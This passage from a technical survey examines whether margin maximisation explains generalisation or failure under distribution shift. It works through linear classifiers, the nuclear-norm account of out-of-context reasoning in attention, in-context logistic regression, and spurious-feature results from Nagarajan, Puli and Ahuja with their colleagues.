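$$y_i\, w \cdot (x_i + \delta) = y_i\, w \cdot x_i + y_i\, w \cdot \delta \ \ge\ 1 - \|w\|\,\|\delta\| \ >\ 0,$$

so the classifier labels the test input correctly. The first inequality holds because $w \cdot \delta$ can't exceed $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$ in size. The max-margin solution has the smallest norm that allows these margins, so it makes the guaranteed radius $1/\|w\|$ as large as possible.

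The proof makes no assumption about the distribution of the displacements. Each test input can move in its own direction, and an adversary who knows $w$ can choose that direction. In the four-point example, the max-margin weights guarantee nearly three times the radius that the weights $(0, 1)$ do. So for this type of shift, we can predict before testing which classifier will withstand the larger worst-case displacement.

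A large margin also helps against random noise. If the entries of $\delta$ are independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation $\sigma$, then $w \cdot \delta$ has standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, so an example with a margin of exactly 1 is misclassified with probability $\Phi(-1/(\sigma\|w\|))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the max-margin weights mislabel about 0.2% of noisy copies of the four points, against about 8% for $(0, 1)$. With 10,000 features and the same $\sigma$, the noise has a typical length of 50. Noise can be much longer than the guaranteed radius without doing much harm, because only its component along $w$ affects the score.

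The guarantee applies better to corrupted copies of known examples than to new examples. A photograph of a new patient's skin lesion may have no training example within the radius, because it isn't a slightly altered version of a training photograph. The guarantee also doesn't cover displacements longer than the radius.

### Inferring a fact that training never stated

A language model that learns during fine-tuning that Alice lives in Paris can sometimes infer that she speaks French. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, call this out-of-context reasoning because the model draws on facts stored in its weights rather than in its prompt. Their analysis is the strongest case that margin maximisation explains success on new distributions.

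They turned the problem into a small recall task with $n$ pairs, each made up of a fact (lives in Paris) and an implication (speaks French). Each subject belongs to a group that shares one pair. Training includes the fact for every subject, but the implication for only $m_{\text{train}}$ subjects in each group. The model is tested on the implications for the other $m_{\text{test}}$ subjects. Every token in a test question appears in training, but never with this subject and relation together. A test question isn't a small displacement of any training question, so the radius argument doesn't apply.

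The model has a single attention layer without the softmax. Its input consists of a subject, a relation and an end marker. In the main analysis, attention always gives the subject $s$ and the relation $r$ equal weight, so the score of an answer $a$ is

$$f((s, r), a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r).$$

The matrix $W$ therefore works as a lookup table with a row for each answer and a column for each subject and relation. The margin here is a class margin, not the token margin of the softmax theorems, so the relevant theorem is Lyu and Li's on homogeneous networks.

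In a real transformer, this table is a product $W_O W_V^\top$. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what attention reads from each token, and the output matrix $W_O$ determines what the layer writes. Huang and colleagues compared training $W$ directly with training the two factors separately. If the factors' inner dimension is at least the dimension of the token vectors, both versions can represent the same functions, so any difference in how they handle unseen implications must come from training.

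The two versions lead to different max-margin problems, though both require the correct answer to score at least 1 higher than every wrong answer on every training question. Direct training minimises the Frobenius norm of $W$ subject to these constraints. Separate training leads to the problem of minimising the nuclear norm, for the same reason as with key and query matrices.

### How the norm fills the gap

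A group with one training subject, Alice, and one test subject, Bob, is enough to show the difference. The full problem breaks up into $n - 1$ copies of a small one, plus a part that separates cities from languages. The small problem concerns the table

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & g \end{pmatrix},$$

whose rows are "Paris" and "French" and whose columns are Alice and Bob. Each entry measures how strongly the subject favours that answer over others of the same type. The constraints require at least 1 for the three statements in the training data, and the optimal solution gives them exactly 1. They don't require any particular value of $g$, which measures how strongly the model favours French over other languages for Bob.

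The Frobenius norm of this table is $\sqrt{3 + g^2}$, which is smallest at $g = 0$. For $g$ between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt{4 + (1 - g)^2}$, which is smallest at $g = 1$.

| $g$ | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The Frobenius norm penalises any non-zero value that the constraints don't require. The nuclear norm also depends on how the rows and columns relate to one another. At $g = 0$ the table has two non-zero singular values, 1.62 and 0.62. At $g = 1$ its rows are identical and its only non-zero singular value is 2. Completing Bob's column the same way as Alice's therefore lowers the nuclear norm but raises the Frobenius norm.

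The saving is smaller when a group has more test subjects than training subjects, because the model has to fill in more entries. With one training subject and three test subjects, the square of the nuclear norm is $5 + 3g^2 + 2\sqrt{3}(1 - g)$ for $g$ between 0 and 1. Its minimum is at $g = 1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58. In general, Huang and colleagues prove that the nuclear-norm solution gives every unseen implication a margin of at least

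$$\min\left\{\sqrt{m_{\text{train}}/m_{\text{test}}},\ 1\right\}.$$

The Frobenius-norm solution gives the correct implication a margin of exactly 0 over the other implications. It scores languages above other kinds of answer, but it gives every language the same score.

This bound depends only on the ratio of training to test subjects. One training subject for every hundred test subjects still gives a margin of 0.1, and any positive margin is enough for a correct answer. A small margin mainly slows the fall in test loss. With one training subject for every three test subjects, as the weights grow along the nuclear-norm solution, the test margin is at least $0.58M$ when the training margin is $M$. The test loss is then at most roughly the training loss raised to the power 0.58, so a training loss of $10^{-6}$ implies a test loss of at most about $3 \times 10^{-4}$.

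### What the synthetic experiment isolates

Huang and colleagues tested both versions with 80 subjects and 20 pairs. Each group had four subjects, and training included the implication for one of them. Both models reached zero training loss, but only the factorised model reached zero test loss. The weights linking test subjects to implications were zero in the directly trained model, while in the factorised model they followed much the same pattern as the weights for training subjects.

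Huang and colleagues also analysed the directly trained model when its attention weights can change. They proved that if all the entries of $W$ start equal and the attention weights start at a matching constant, the test loss never falls below $\log n$, however long training lasts. This is the loss from guessing evenly among the implications, about 3.0 for 20 pairs.

The comparison is an unusually clean intervention because the data and the set of functions the model can represent stay the same. However, both versions maximise a margin, so the intervention is on the norm used to measure the margin rather than on the margin's size. Huang and colleagues' formulas show how close the two optimal solutions are. For 20 pairs and a one-to-three split, the solution that fails on the test has a training margin about 8% larger relative to the Frobenius norm, while the one that succeeds has a training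 margin about 6% larger relative to the nuclear norm. A large margin is therefore not enough to predict which of the two will generalise.

Many theoretical studies of attention merge pairs of matrices to simplify the analysis, on the grounds that this doesn't affect what the model can represent. But in this task, merging the output and value matrices reverses the prediction about new questions. Huang and colleagues therefore advise caution with merged matrices in studies of training. Their warning applies to many of the theorems about gradient descent on attention, because they merge the key and query matrices.

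The theorem requires the inner dimension of the factors to be at least the rank of the optimal solution, which is 39 for 20 pairs and this split. Huang and colleagues found that the factorised model still generalised well with an inner dimension of only 4, so the effect may extend beyond the cases the proof covers.

### The same behaviour in language models

Huang and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in language models by fine-tuning five open models that are now about two years old. They used invented names and five fact-implication pairs for each type of association. The training data included the facts for every subject but the implications for only 20% of them, which could mean four subjects per group.

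One association used real pairs of cities and languages. Another mismatched the same cities and languages, for example Paris with Japanese. The other three connected unrelated things, such as a person's sport and their taste in music. The table shows the average rank each model gave the intended answer among ten candidates, where 0 means the model always put it first.

| Model | City–language, real | City–language, mismatched | Country–programming language | Profession–colour | Sport–music |
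|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Ranking all ten candidates at random would give an average of 4.5. A model that recognised the right type of answer but guessed among the five options would average 2, and 17 of the 20 results for invented associations are better than that. The exceptions are Qwen's results for mismatched languages and programming languages, and Mistral's for mismatched languages. The three runs behind Qwen's 4.55 varied widely, with a standard error of 2.33.

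The near-perfect results for real city-language pairs are the least informative about the theory. The models had probably learned in pre-training that people in Paris speak French, so they could answer correctly without learning the connection from the new examples. The invented associations are a better test, because the models had to learn the connection during fine-tuning.

Even these results don't show that the nuclear norm is the cause. All five models have separate output and value matrices, and there is no language model with merged ones for comparison. The theory also can't explain the variation in the table. With one training subject for every four test subjects, it gives the same minimum margin of 0.5 for every association. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real pairs do better because they agree with what the models had already learned, a factor the theory leaves out.

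### Generalisation and hallucination from one mechanism

Huang and colleagues call the results with invented associations "hallucination". After fine-tuning on examples that happen to connect where people live with the programming language they use, a model may conclude from where a new person, Raul, lives that he codes in Java. Mathematically, this inference is no different from the inference that he speaks French. In the recall task, both implications are just tokens that occurred with a particular fact, so the nuclear-norm solution gives them the same margin.

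The theory therefore explains why a model extends a pattern to new subjects after seeing very few examples. It explains success only when the pattern also holds for those subjects. If every resident of Paris in the training data codes in Java, we can't tell from the data or the theory whether this is a coincidence. A low rank in the last four columns of the table means that the model has learned the association in the training data, which is good only if the association also holds outside that data.

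The theorem also covers a much simpler setting than a full language model, with one layer of linear attention, a separate, orthogonal vector for every token, groups of equal size and a one-to-one match between facts and implications. The positive result for the factorised model assumes fixed attention weights, and Huang and colleagues leave changing weights to future work. The proof that the favourable solution is unique also needs an assumption that excludes certain degenerate solutions.

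Another gap is that the theorem doesn't guarantee that training the factorised model reaches the nuclear-norm solution. It shows only that any limiting direction is a KKT point, while the formula for the test margin applies to the best solution. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro's result on linear networks would close this gap for problems with two classes. Huang and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the result extends to problems with many possible answers under mild assumptions. The zero test loss in their experiment suggests that training reached a solution with the right properties in at least that case.

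### Copying from the context

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* includes a transfer experiment in addition to its max-margin theorem. In its task, the model sees a sequence of random Gaussian vectors, the last of which is correlated with one earlier vector. The model must find that earlier vector and predict the one that followed it. Memorising particular pairs doesn't help, because every sequence contains new random vectors.

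The experiment tested whether a full transformer trained on this task had learned something specific to Gaussian data. The researchers froze its internal layers, replaced its input and output layers, and trained only the new layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters often used to test learning from a few examples. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation that a model trained from scratch needed. This is good evidence that the frozen layers contained a reusable copying mechanism, but weaker evidence of out-of-distribution generalisation, because the new layers were trained on Omniglot. The experiment also didn't vary the margin, so it can't show whether margin maximisation produced the mechanism.

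The theorem concerns a much simpler model and doesn't involve shifted data, but its max-margin solution has a consequence for new inputs. Like any solution to a Frobenius-norm problem of this form, it is a combination of terms from the training set, here

$$(x_{\text{match}} - x_{\text{other}})\, q^\top,$$

where $q$ is a training query. Multiplying this matrix by a new query that is orthogonal to all the training queries gives zero. Every token in the context then has the same attention logit, and the model can't find the match. This is the same weakness that left Bob's language undecided in the directly trained recall model.

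A matrix proportional to the identity would avoid this problem. It would pick out an exact copy of the query from any set of vectors of equal length, because a vector has a larger inner product with itself than with any other vector of the same length. With enough varied training queries, the max-margin solution might come close to the identity, but the theorem doesn't establish this. Training also didn't always get close to the max-margin solution. In some configurations, the cosine similarity between the trained weights and that solution generally reached only 0.8 to 0.95 within the training budget. The experiments didn't show whether these runs were slow or were heading in another direction. The paper also leaves open whether training separate key and query matrices would lead to the nuclear-norm solution instead.

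### Classification from examples in the prompt

A transformer can also maximise a margin while it processes an input, without changing its weights. This can happen during in-context learning, where the prompt contains labelled examples and the model must work out the rule that connects them. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (Zhang and Cao, 2026) analyses a version in which the model receives $n$ examples and outputs the weights $\theta$ of a linear classifier for them.

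They showed that a softmax attention layer can carry out one step of training on those examples. The layer uses its current estimate $\theta$ as the query and gives example $i$ an attention logit of $-y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i$, which is minus the example's margin. It then updates the estimate by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \sum_i s_i\, y_i x_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{e^{-y_i\, \theta \cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{-y_j\, \theta \cdot x_j}},$$

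where $\alpha$ is a step size. Examples with small margins get the most attention. This update is exactly a step of gradient descent on the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, with the gradient divided by the current loss. Repeating the layer $L$ times carries out $L$ steps, and the direction of $\theta$ approaches the max-margin solution for the examples in the prompt. The remaining error is at most of order $\log n/(\alpha L)$.

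Zhang and Cao also showed that training can produce such a layer. They trained a single layer to imitate one step of ordinary gradient descent and then applied it repeatedly. The layer learned the normalised version instead, which divides the gradient by the loss. The two versions are hard to tell apart on the training data because the loss at a random starting estimate is nearly constant when there are many examples and features, so dividing by it only changes the step size.

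The max-margin solution appears only in the output $\theta$, as depth increases. The layer's own weights converged to finite values, and its attention stayed spread over all the examples. Training therefore didn't maximise the margin in the sense of the token-selection theorems, where the weights grow without bound and attention concentrates on selected tokens.

This work does test a distribution shift. In training, the features were independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. The theoretical guarantee covers any distribution with mean zero, an invertible covariance matrix and a log-concave density, which means that the logarithm of the density is a concave function. Laplace distributions and uniform distributions centred on zero are examples. With high probability, the distance between the normalised output and the true direction is at most of order

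$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha L} + \frac{d}{n},$$

apart from a logarithmic factor in the second term, where $d$ is the number of features. The first term is the error from using a finite number of layers, and the second is the distance between the max-margin solution and the true rule.

In experiments with 500 examples and 20 or 30 features, the error became small as the number of layers grew, whether the features were correlated Gaussian, Laplace or uniform. The guarantee didn't strictly apply to the uniform features, because they ranged from 0 to 1 and so didn't have a mean of zero.

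The shift is mild in that the examples in a test prompt come from the new distribution, so the model fits its classifier to shifted data. The labels also still follow a linear rule without noise. In Huang and colleagues' task, by contrast, the model gets no example of the implication it must infer for a test subject.

Zhang and Cao attribute the success under distribution shift to the output's convergence to the max-margin solution. Their proof uses that convergence but doesn't show that the large margin is necessary. By a standard result in learning theory, any linear rule that labels all $n$ examples correctly has an error rate of order $d/n$ on further inputs from the same distribution, up to a logarithmic factor and however small its margin. Zhang and Cao found that ordinary gradient descent had larger errors than their model after the same number of steps, but ordinary gradient descent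 converges to the same max-margin solution, only more slowly. A test of the margin's role would compare the max-margin rule with a small-margin rule that also labels every example in the prompt correctly.

Other work on in-context classification doesn't fill this gap. According to Zhang and Cao, Frei and Vardi (2025) trained a single layer of linear attention to classify data in which each class forms a Gaussian cloud, and proved that it generalises to new prompts, but only those from the training distribution.

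## The view that margin maximisation explains failure on new distributions

A classifier with a large margin still labels test inputs correctly if they stay close to the training examples. When a feature's correlation with the label reverses, inputs can move much further away, and the max-margin solution may have put weight on that feature. Some researchers therefore see margin maximisation as a cause of failure under distribution shift. Their proofs concern linear classifiers, for which one can calculate exactly when a spurious feature gets weight and how much harm it does.

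### A wider margin that fails

An example is a dataset with two features, the first invariant and the second spurious. Most examples lie at $y(1, 2)$, where $y$ is the label, so the positive ones are at $(1, 2)$ and the negative ones at $(-1, -2)$. The rest lie at $y(5, -2)$. The first feature always has the same sign as the label, but the second does only for the majority.

The max-margin problem requires

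$$w_1 + 2w_2 \ge 1 \ \text{ (majority)}, \qquad 5w_1 - 2w_2 \ge 1 \ \text{ (minority)}.$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are $(1/3, 1/3)$, which put the boundary about 2.12 from the nearest examples. The weights $(1, 0)$, which use only the invariant feature, put it at a distance of 1.

If the spurious feature flips for the majority, these examples lie at $y(1, -2)$. Their margin under the max-margin weights is $1/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$, so the classifier gets all of them wrong, although the weights $(1, 0)$ would still get them right. The guarantee for small displacements doesn't apply here, because the flip moves each example by 4 and the guarantee covers only moves of less than 2.12.

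The max-margin solution uses the spurious feature because doing so lowers the overall norm of the weights. At $(1, 0)$, the minority examples have a margin of 5, which is 4 more than required. Giving the second, spurious feature a little weight reduces that margin but raises the margin of the majority, so the first weight can shrink by enough to lower the norm.

The result depends on how large the surplus is. If we move the minority to $y(m, -2)$, with $m$ between 1 and 9, the max-margin weights are

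$$w_1 = \frac{2}{m+1}, \qquad w_2 = \frac{m-1}{2(m+1)},$$

and the flipped majority examples have a margin of $(3-m)/(m+1)$.

| $m$ | Max-margin weights | Distance to the boundary in training | Margin of the majority after the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | (0.67, 0.17) | 1.46 | 0.33 |
| 3 | (0.50, 0.25) | 1.79 | 0.00 |
| 5 | (0.33, 0.33) | 2.12 | −0.33 |
| 9 | (0.20, 0.40) | 2.24 | −0.60 |

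In this family of datasets, the wider the training margin, the worse the result after the flip. But the classifier can give the spurious feature some weight without making any errors, as it does at $m = 2$. So proving that the max-margin solution uses a spurious feature does not prove that it fails.

### When a spurious feature gets no weight

The first row of the table is a case that puzzled Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They considered a dataset with an invariant feature equal to $y$ and a spurious feature equal to $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise, where $p$ is at least one half but less than 1. It is a simplified version of a well-known image task in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. The examples occupy four points, and the constraints are

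$$w_1 + Bw_2 \ge 1, \qquad w_1 - Bw_2 \ge 1.$$

Adding them gives $w_1 \ge 1$, so the max-margin weights are $(1, 0)$. This holds however strong the correlation is, because the max-margin solution depends on where the examples lie, not on how many there are at each point. A single exception among a million examples is enough to remove all weight from the spurious feature, but image classifiers do rely on backgrounds.

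To see when other datasets leave the spurious feature without weight, recall that the max-margin weights are a combination of support vectors, $\sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$ with non-negative coefficients $\alpha_i$. If the spurious feature is always $B$ or $-B$, its weight is

$$w_{\text{sp}} = B\,(A_{\text{maj}} - A_{\text{min}}),$$

where $A_{\text{maj}}$ and $A_{\text{min}}$ are the total coefficients of the majority and the minority. The spurious feature therefore gets no weight exactly when the two totals are equal. At the four points, each total is 1/2. In the dataset with $m = 5$, the totals are 7/36 and 1/36, and multiplying the difference by $B = 2$ gives the weight of 1/3.

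There is also a simpler reason why flipping the spurious feature causes no errors on the four points. The flip turns each point into another of the four, so a classifier that gets all the training data right also gets every flipped input right. With $m = 5$, the flip produces a combination of features that never occurs in training.

### Geometric skew

Nagarajan and colleagues wanted to know why real tasks don't behave like the four points. They restricted their analysis to tasks that ought to be easy, in which the invariant features determine the label perfectly and keep the same distribution at test time. The spurious feature has only two values in training and is independent of the invariant features once the label is known. These restrictions rule out several more obvious reasons for failure. For example, if the invariant features only partly predicted the label, the spurious feature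 would supply real extra information.

The dataset with $m = 5$ breaks the independence condition, because its minority has systematically larger invariant features. In an easy task, majority and minority examples of a class come from the same distribution of invariant features, so any difference between them must come from sampling. Nagarajan and colleagues observed that the norm of a max-margin classifier on the invariant features grows with the number of training examples. They don't prove this, but suspect it happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples that a classifier needs large weights to fit. Since the minority is a small sample, a classifier can fit it with smaller weights.

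Let $w_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the invariant features that give every training example a margin of at least 1, and let $w_{\text{min}}$ be the smallest that do so for the minority examples alone. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between their norms a geometric skew. With $m = 5$, the norms are 1 and 0.2.

A short calculation shows how the skew rewards the use of the spurious feature. Suppose $B = 1$, and combine a spurious weight of 1 with the invariant weights $2w_{\text{min}}$. The spurious feature gives each majority example a margin of 1. It takes 1 away from each minority example, but $2w_{\text{min}}$ gives back at least 2. As long as $w_{\text{min}}$ doesn't put any majority example on the wrong side, every margin is at least 1, and the squared norm is

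$$1 + 4\|w_{\text{min}}\|^2.$$

Fitting the training data with only invariant features requires a squared weight norm of $\|w_{\text{all}}\|^2$. If the minority examples can be fitted with a small enough norm, combining spurious and invariant features gives a smaller total, so the max-margin solution can't rely on invariant features alone.

With $r = \|w_{\text{min}}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and $B = 1$, the theorem of Nagarajan and colleagues states, in its simplified form, that

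$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \ \le\ w_{\text{sp}} \ \le\ \frac{1}{r} - 1.$$

The full version adds corrections to the lower bound that become small when the spurious feature or $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ is large.

Flipping the spurious feature lowers the margin of a majority example by $2w_{\text{sp}}$. If $r$ is close to 0, the spurious weight is at least about 1, so the margin of a majority example that starts at 1 falls to about $-1$ or lower. If $r$ is above 2/3, the spurious weight is below 1/2, so flipping the spurious feature does not change the predicted label of any majority example in the training set. Between 1/16 and 2/3, the bounds do not determine whether flipping causes errors. The lower bound guarantees errors only when $r$ is below 1/16, and it is positive only when $r$ is below 1/4. Nagarajan and colleagues present the bounds as a guide to the effect of the skew rather than as tight estimates.

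The theorem predicts the direction of the effect. As the correlation in the training data gets stronger, the minority shrinks, $r$ falls and the classifier should rely more on the spurious feature.

### Tests on images

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this prediction on the task of telling handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 in the MNIST dataset. They converted each image into 50,000 random features, enough to make the classes linearly separable, and added one spurious feature. Its sign matched the label in a fraction of the training examples, which they varied from half to all, and in none of the test examples. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell steadily as this fraction grew. A similar experiment with two classes from CIFAR-10 gave a similar result. In both experiments, the norm needed to fit the training set grew with the number of training examples, as the explanation requires.

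This is good evidence for the linear case, because the classifier is the max-margin solution itself and only the strength of the correlation varies. The evidence for deep networks is less direct. It comes from three experiments with residual networks (ResNets), which were standard image classifiers when the paper appeared.

In the first experiment, they drew a line on each CIFAR-10 image. For half of the training images, the colour of the line indicated the class. Accuracy fell by roughly 10% or more when the colour was no longer correlated with the class.

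The second experiment used photographs of cats and dogs, tinted blue or green independently of the label. Only 0.1% of the training images, about 20, were greenish. When every test image was greenish, accuracy fell by roughly 20% or more. Nagarajan and colleagues explained the drop by a spurious feature less visible than the tint itself, the difference between the blue and green channels. The sum of the two channels contains the same picture whatever the tint. The difference also contains the picture, but multiplied by a positive number in bluish images and a negative one in greenish images. Using the difference therefore increases a classifier's margin on nearly all the training images but reduces it on greenish ones. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were greenish.

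In the third experiment, every CIFAR-10 image had a line in its last colour channel, whatever its class. Making the line brighter at test time reduced accuracy by at least 27%. A version with two features shows how a large margin could cause this. The first feature is the label $y$ and the second is $y + s$, where $s$ is 0.5 or −0.5 at random. The second feature is redundant, but it always has the right sign in training. The max-margin weights are $(0.8, 0.4)$, because spreading the weight over both features lowers the norm. If $s$ becomes 4 at test time, a negative example lies at $(-1, 3)$ and gets a score of $-0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4$, so the classifier labels it positive. With weights $(1, 0)$, the change in $s$ would not have affected the score.

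In a control experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues also removed the picture from the last channel and left only the line. The shift then did no harm. This fits their explanation, since using a channel with no information about the class would not help a classifier. However, it would also fit any other explanation of why the original network used that channel.

Nagarajan and colleagues did not measure a margin in any of the ResNet experiments or compare the trained network with a max-margin solution. As a substitute for the norm, they used the distance the weights had moved from their starting values. This distance grew with the number of training examples when the learning rate was fixed, but levelled off when the learning rate decayed. They present the link between the geometric argument and these networks as an intuition, and note that gradient descent stopped after a finite time can rely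 on spurious features even without geometric skew.

They also considered spurious information spread over many features. Suppose one invariant feature and $D$ spurious features all take values of 1 or −1, and each spurious feature independently agrees with the label more than 60% of the time. For large enough $D$, the spurious features together separate the training data with high probability, and the norm of their weights is at least $0.1\sqrt{D}$ times the invariant weight. With 10,000 spurious features, the norm is at least ten times the invariant weight. The classifier then relies mainly on features that are individually poor predictors, even though one feature predicts the label perfectly.

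### Noise that helps the shortcut

The MNIST experiment used far more features than training examples, and researchers often blame this kind of excess capacity for shortcut learning. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, showed that the max-margin solution can favour a shortcut even with fewer features than examples. In their data model, the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

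$$x = (Bz,\ y,\ \delta).$$

The first feature, $z$, is spurious. It equals the label $y$ for a share $\rho$ of the examples and $-y$ for the others. The second feature is invariant and equals the label. The remaining $d - 2$ features, $\delta$, are independent Gaussian noise with variance 1, unrelated to the label.

Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with $d = 300$, $B = 10$ and $\rho = 0.9$, then tested it with $\rho = 0.1$. The model classified all the training examples correctly, and its training loss fell to around $10^{-9}$, but its test accuracy was still below 40% after 50,000 passes through the training data. Accuracy was about 90% on test examples whose spurious feature agreed with the label and about 30% on the others, which made up nine-tenths of the test set.

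Without the noise features, this dataset would consist of the same four points as before, and the max-margin solution would ignore the shortcut. The noise matters because a classifier can use it to memorise individual examples. Suppose there are $k$ minority examples, and set the weights on the noise features to

$$w_\delta = \gamma \sum_{i \in \text{minority}} y_i \delta_i.$$

This sum includes each minority example's own noise vector, so the margin of each minority example rises by about $\gamma d$. Majority examples' noise vectors are not in the sum, and their margins change by random amounts of typical size $\gamma\sqrt{kd}$. If $d$ is much larger than $k$, the memorised noise can therefore correct every minority example without causing many majority examples to be misclassified.

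Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, of which 10 are in the minority, with 5,000 noise features and $B = 10$. A weight of 0.16 on the spurious feature gives each majority example a margin of 1.6 and each minority example a margin of −1.6. Noise weights with $\gamma = 0.0006$ add about 3 to each minority margin and change the majority margins by amounts with a standard deviation of 0.13, so with high probability every margin is above 1. The norm of the weights is about 0.21, while a classifier that uses only the invariant feature needs a norm of 1. Combining the spurious feature with memorised noise therefore gives nearly five times the margin of the correct rule, even though there are twice as many examples as features.

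The theorem of Puli and colleagues covers such cases. There are constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $N_0$ such that, for $n > N_0$ training examples with fewer than $n/10$ in the minority, if

$$d \ge C_1 k \log(3n) \quad \text{and} \quad B > C_2\sqrt{d/k},$$

then the max-margin weights satisfy $Bw_z > w_y$ with probability at least $1 - 1/(3n)$. Here $w_z$ and $w_y$ are the weights on the spurious and the invariant feature. The logarithm is there because the classifier must tolerate the worst random change among all the majority examples, and the worst case gets slowly worse as their number grows. The first condition allows $d < n$ as long as the minority is small enough.

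This result implies errors on new examples, which a proof that $w_{\text{sp}}$ is positive does not. The noise in a new example is unrelated to the noise the classifier memorised, so on new examples whose spurious feature disagrees with the label, the margin varies around $w_y - Bw_z$, which is negative, and accuracy is at most 50%. Puli and colleagues criticise the earlier analysis by Nagarajan and colleagues for showing only that the spurious weight is positive, and give an example of a classifier with a positive spurious weight that classifies all the test data correctly.

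It is unclear whether the simulation meets the theorem's conditions. With $\rho = 0.9$ and 1,000 examples, the minority has about 100 members, which is right at the limit of $n/10$. The condition on $d$ would hold only if $C_1$ were below about 0.38. The model could also fail because the large factor $B$ makes gradient descent learn the spurious feature first. The simulation shows that the model fails, but the argument that the max-margin solution causes the failure depends on the theorem.

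### How much depends on scale

The factor $B$ does more in this model than speed up learning. The invariant feature always has the value $y$, so its max-margin weight is the sum of all the coefficients, and

$$w_y = A_{\text{maj}} + A_{\text{min}}, \qquad Bw_z = B^2(A_{\text{maj}} - A_{\text{min}}).$$

With $B = 10$, the shortcut outweighs the invariant feature once $A_{\text{maj}}$ is just over 2% larger than $A_{\text{min}}$. This can't happen with $B = 1$, because no coefficient is negative. The max-margin solution might still give the shortcut some weight, but accuracy on new minority examples couldn't fall below 50%.

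The failure in this model therefore requires a spurious feature that is larger than the invariant one. Someone who knew the features could prevent it by rescaling the inputs, without changing the bias towards large margins. Puli and colleagues reasonably chose a large $B$ to match evidence that networks typically learn shortcuts first. But a deep network learns its own internal features, and their sizes are hard to predict. To predict whether such a network would fail, we would need to measure the features' relative sizes or have a theory of them.

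### The case without noise

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, seem at first to contradict this result. Their first example has one invariant and one spurious feature, both binary, and no noise. It is the four-point dataset with a shifted origin. They note that gradient descent on it is biased towards the classifier that uses only the invariant feature, though it converges very slowly. Puli and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the missing noise features. The formula for $w_{\text{sp}}$ supports this explanation, because the coefficients of the two groups balance without noise and adding noise can upset that balance.

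However, Ahuja and colleagues note in a footnote that a max-margin classifier works in this example but not in general. In their more general theorem, standard training means choosing any classifier with the lowest possible training error, which doesn't guarantee good performance when the spurious features can take values at test time that they never had in training. The theorem therefore shows that the training data don't rule out classifiers that use spurious features, but not that gradient descent would choose one.

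Ahuja and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every training method. If the training examples leave a gap on both sides of the true boundary, several boundaries fit in the gap, and the data don't determine which is right. When the invariant features take new values at test time, inputs can fall where these boundaries disagree, and no algorithm can then guarantee the lowest possible error. A max-margin classifier may well fail on such inputs, but we can't attribute the failure to margin maximisation, because no other rule is sure to avoid it.

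### Equal margins instead of large ones

Puli and colleagues propose preferring classifiers that give every training example the same margin. Max-margin classifiers can give some examples margins much larger than the minimum. In the paper's data model, a classifier that relies on the shortcut tends to produce large margins for the majority and small ones for the minority, while the invariant feature gives every example the same margin. They prove that when $d < n$, any linear classifier with equal positive margins on all training examples puts weight only on the invariant feature.

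In the proof, requiring equal margins on all $n$ examples gives $n$ linear equations in the $d$ weights. A classifier that uses only the invariant feature satisfies them, and the random noise ensures that no other classifier does, provided that the sample includes both majority and minority examples. With more features than examples, many classifiers have equal margins, so equal margins no longer determine the right one. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters because modern networks usually have more weights than training examples.

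The theorem also depends on the invariant feature having the same size in every example. In the dataset with majority points at $y(1, 2)$ and minority points at $y(5, -2)$, equal margins require $w_1 + 2w_2 = 5w_1 - 2w_2$, which gives $w_1 = w_2$. The equal-margin classifier is therefore the max-margin classifier $(1/3, 1/3)$, and it fails after the flip in the same way. A preference for equal margins disfavours the classifier that uses only the invariant feature, because its margins are 1 and 5. The preference helps when the invariant evidence is equally strong in all examples, as it is in Puli and colleagues' model. If some photographs show an animal more clearly than others, the preference could lead the classifier to use the background to compensate for the weaker evidence in the less clear ones.

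Puli and colleagues also designed loss functions that encourage equal margins, so one can test their explanation by changing the margins of a trained network.

### From linear classifiers to attention

These results concern class margins in linear models. Nobody seems to have used the max-margin theorems for softmax attention to prove that attention selects spurious tokens, so extending the results from linear classifiers to attention remains unproved. Some recent work studies how attention fails on unfamiliar inputs, but it explains the errors in other ways or doesn't try to explain them.

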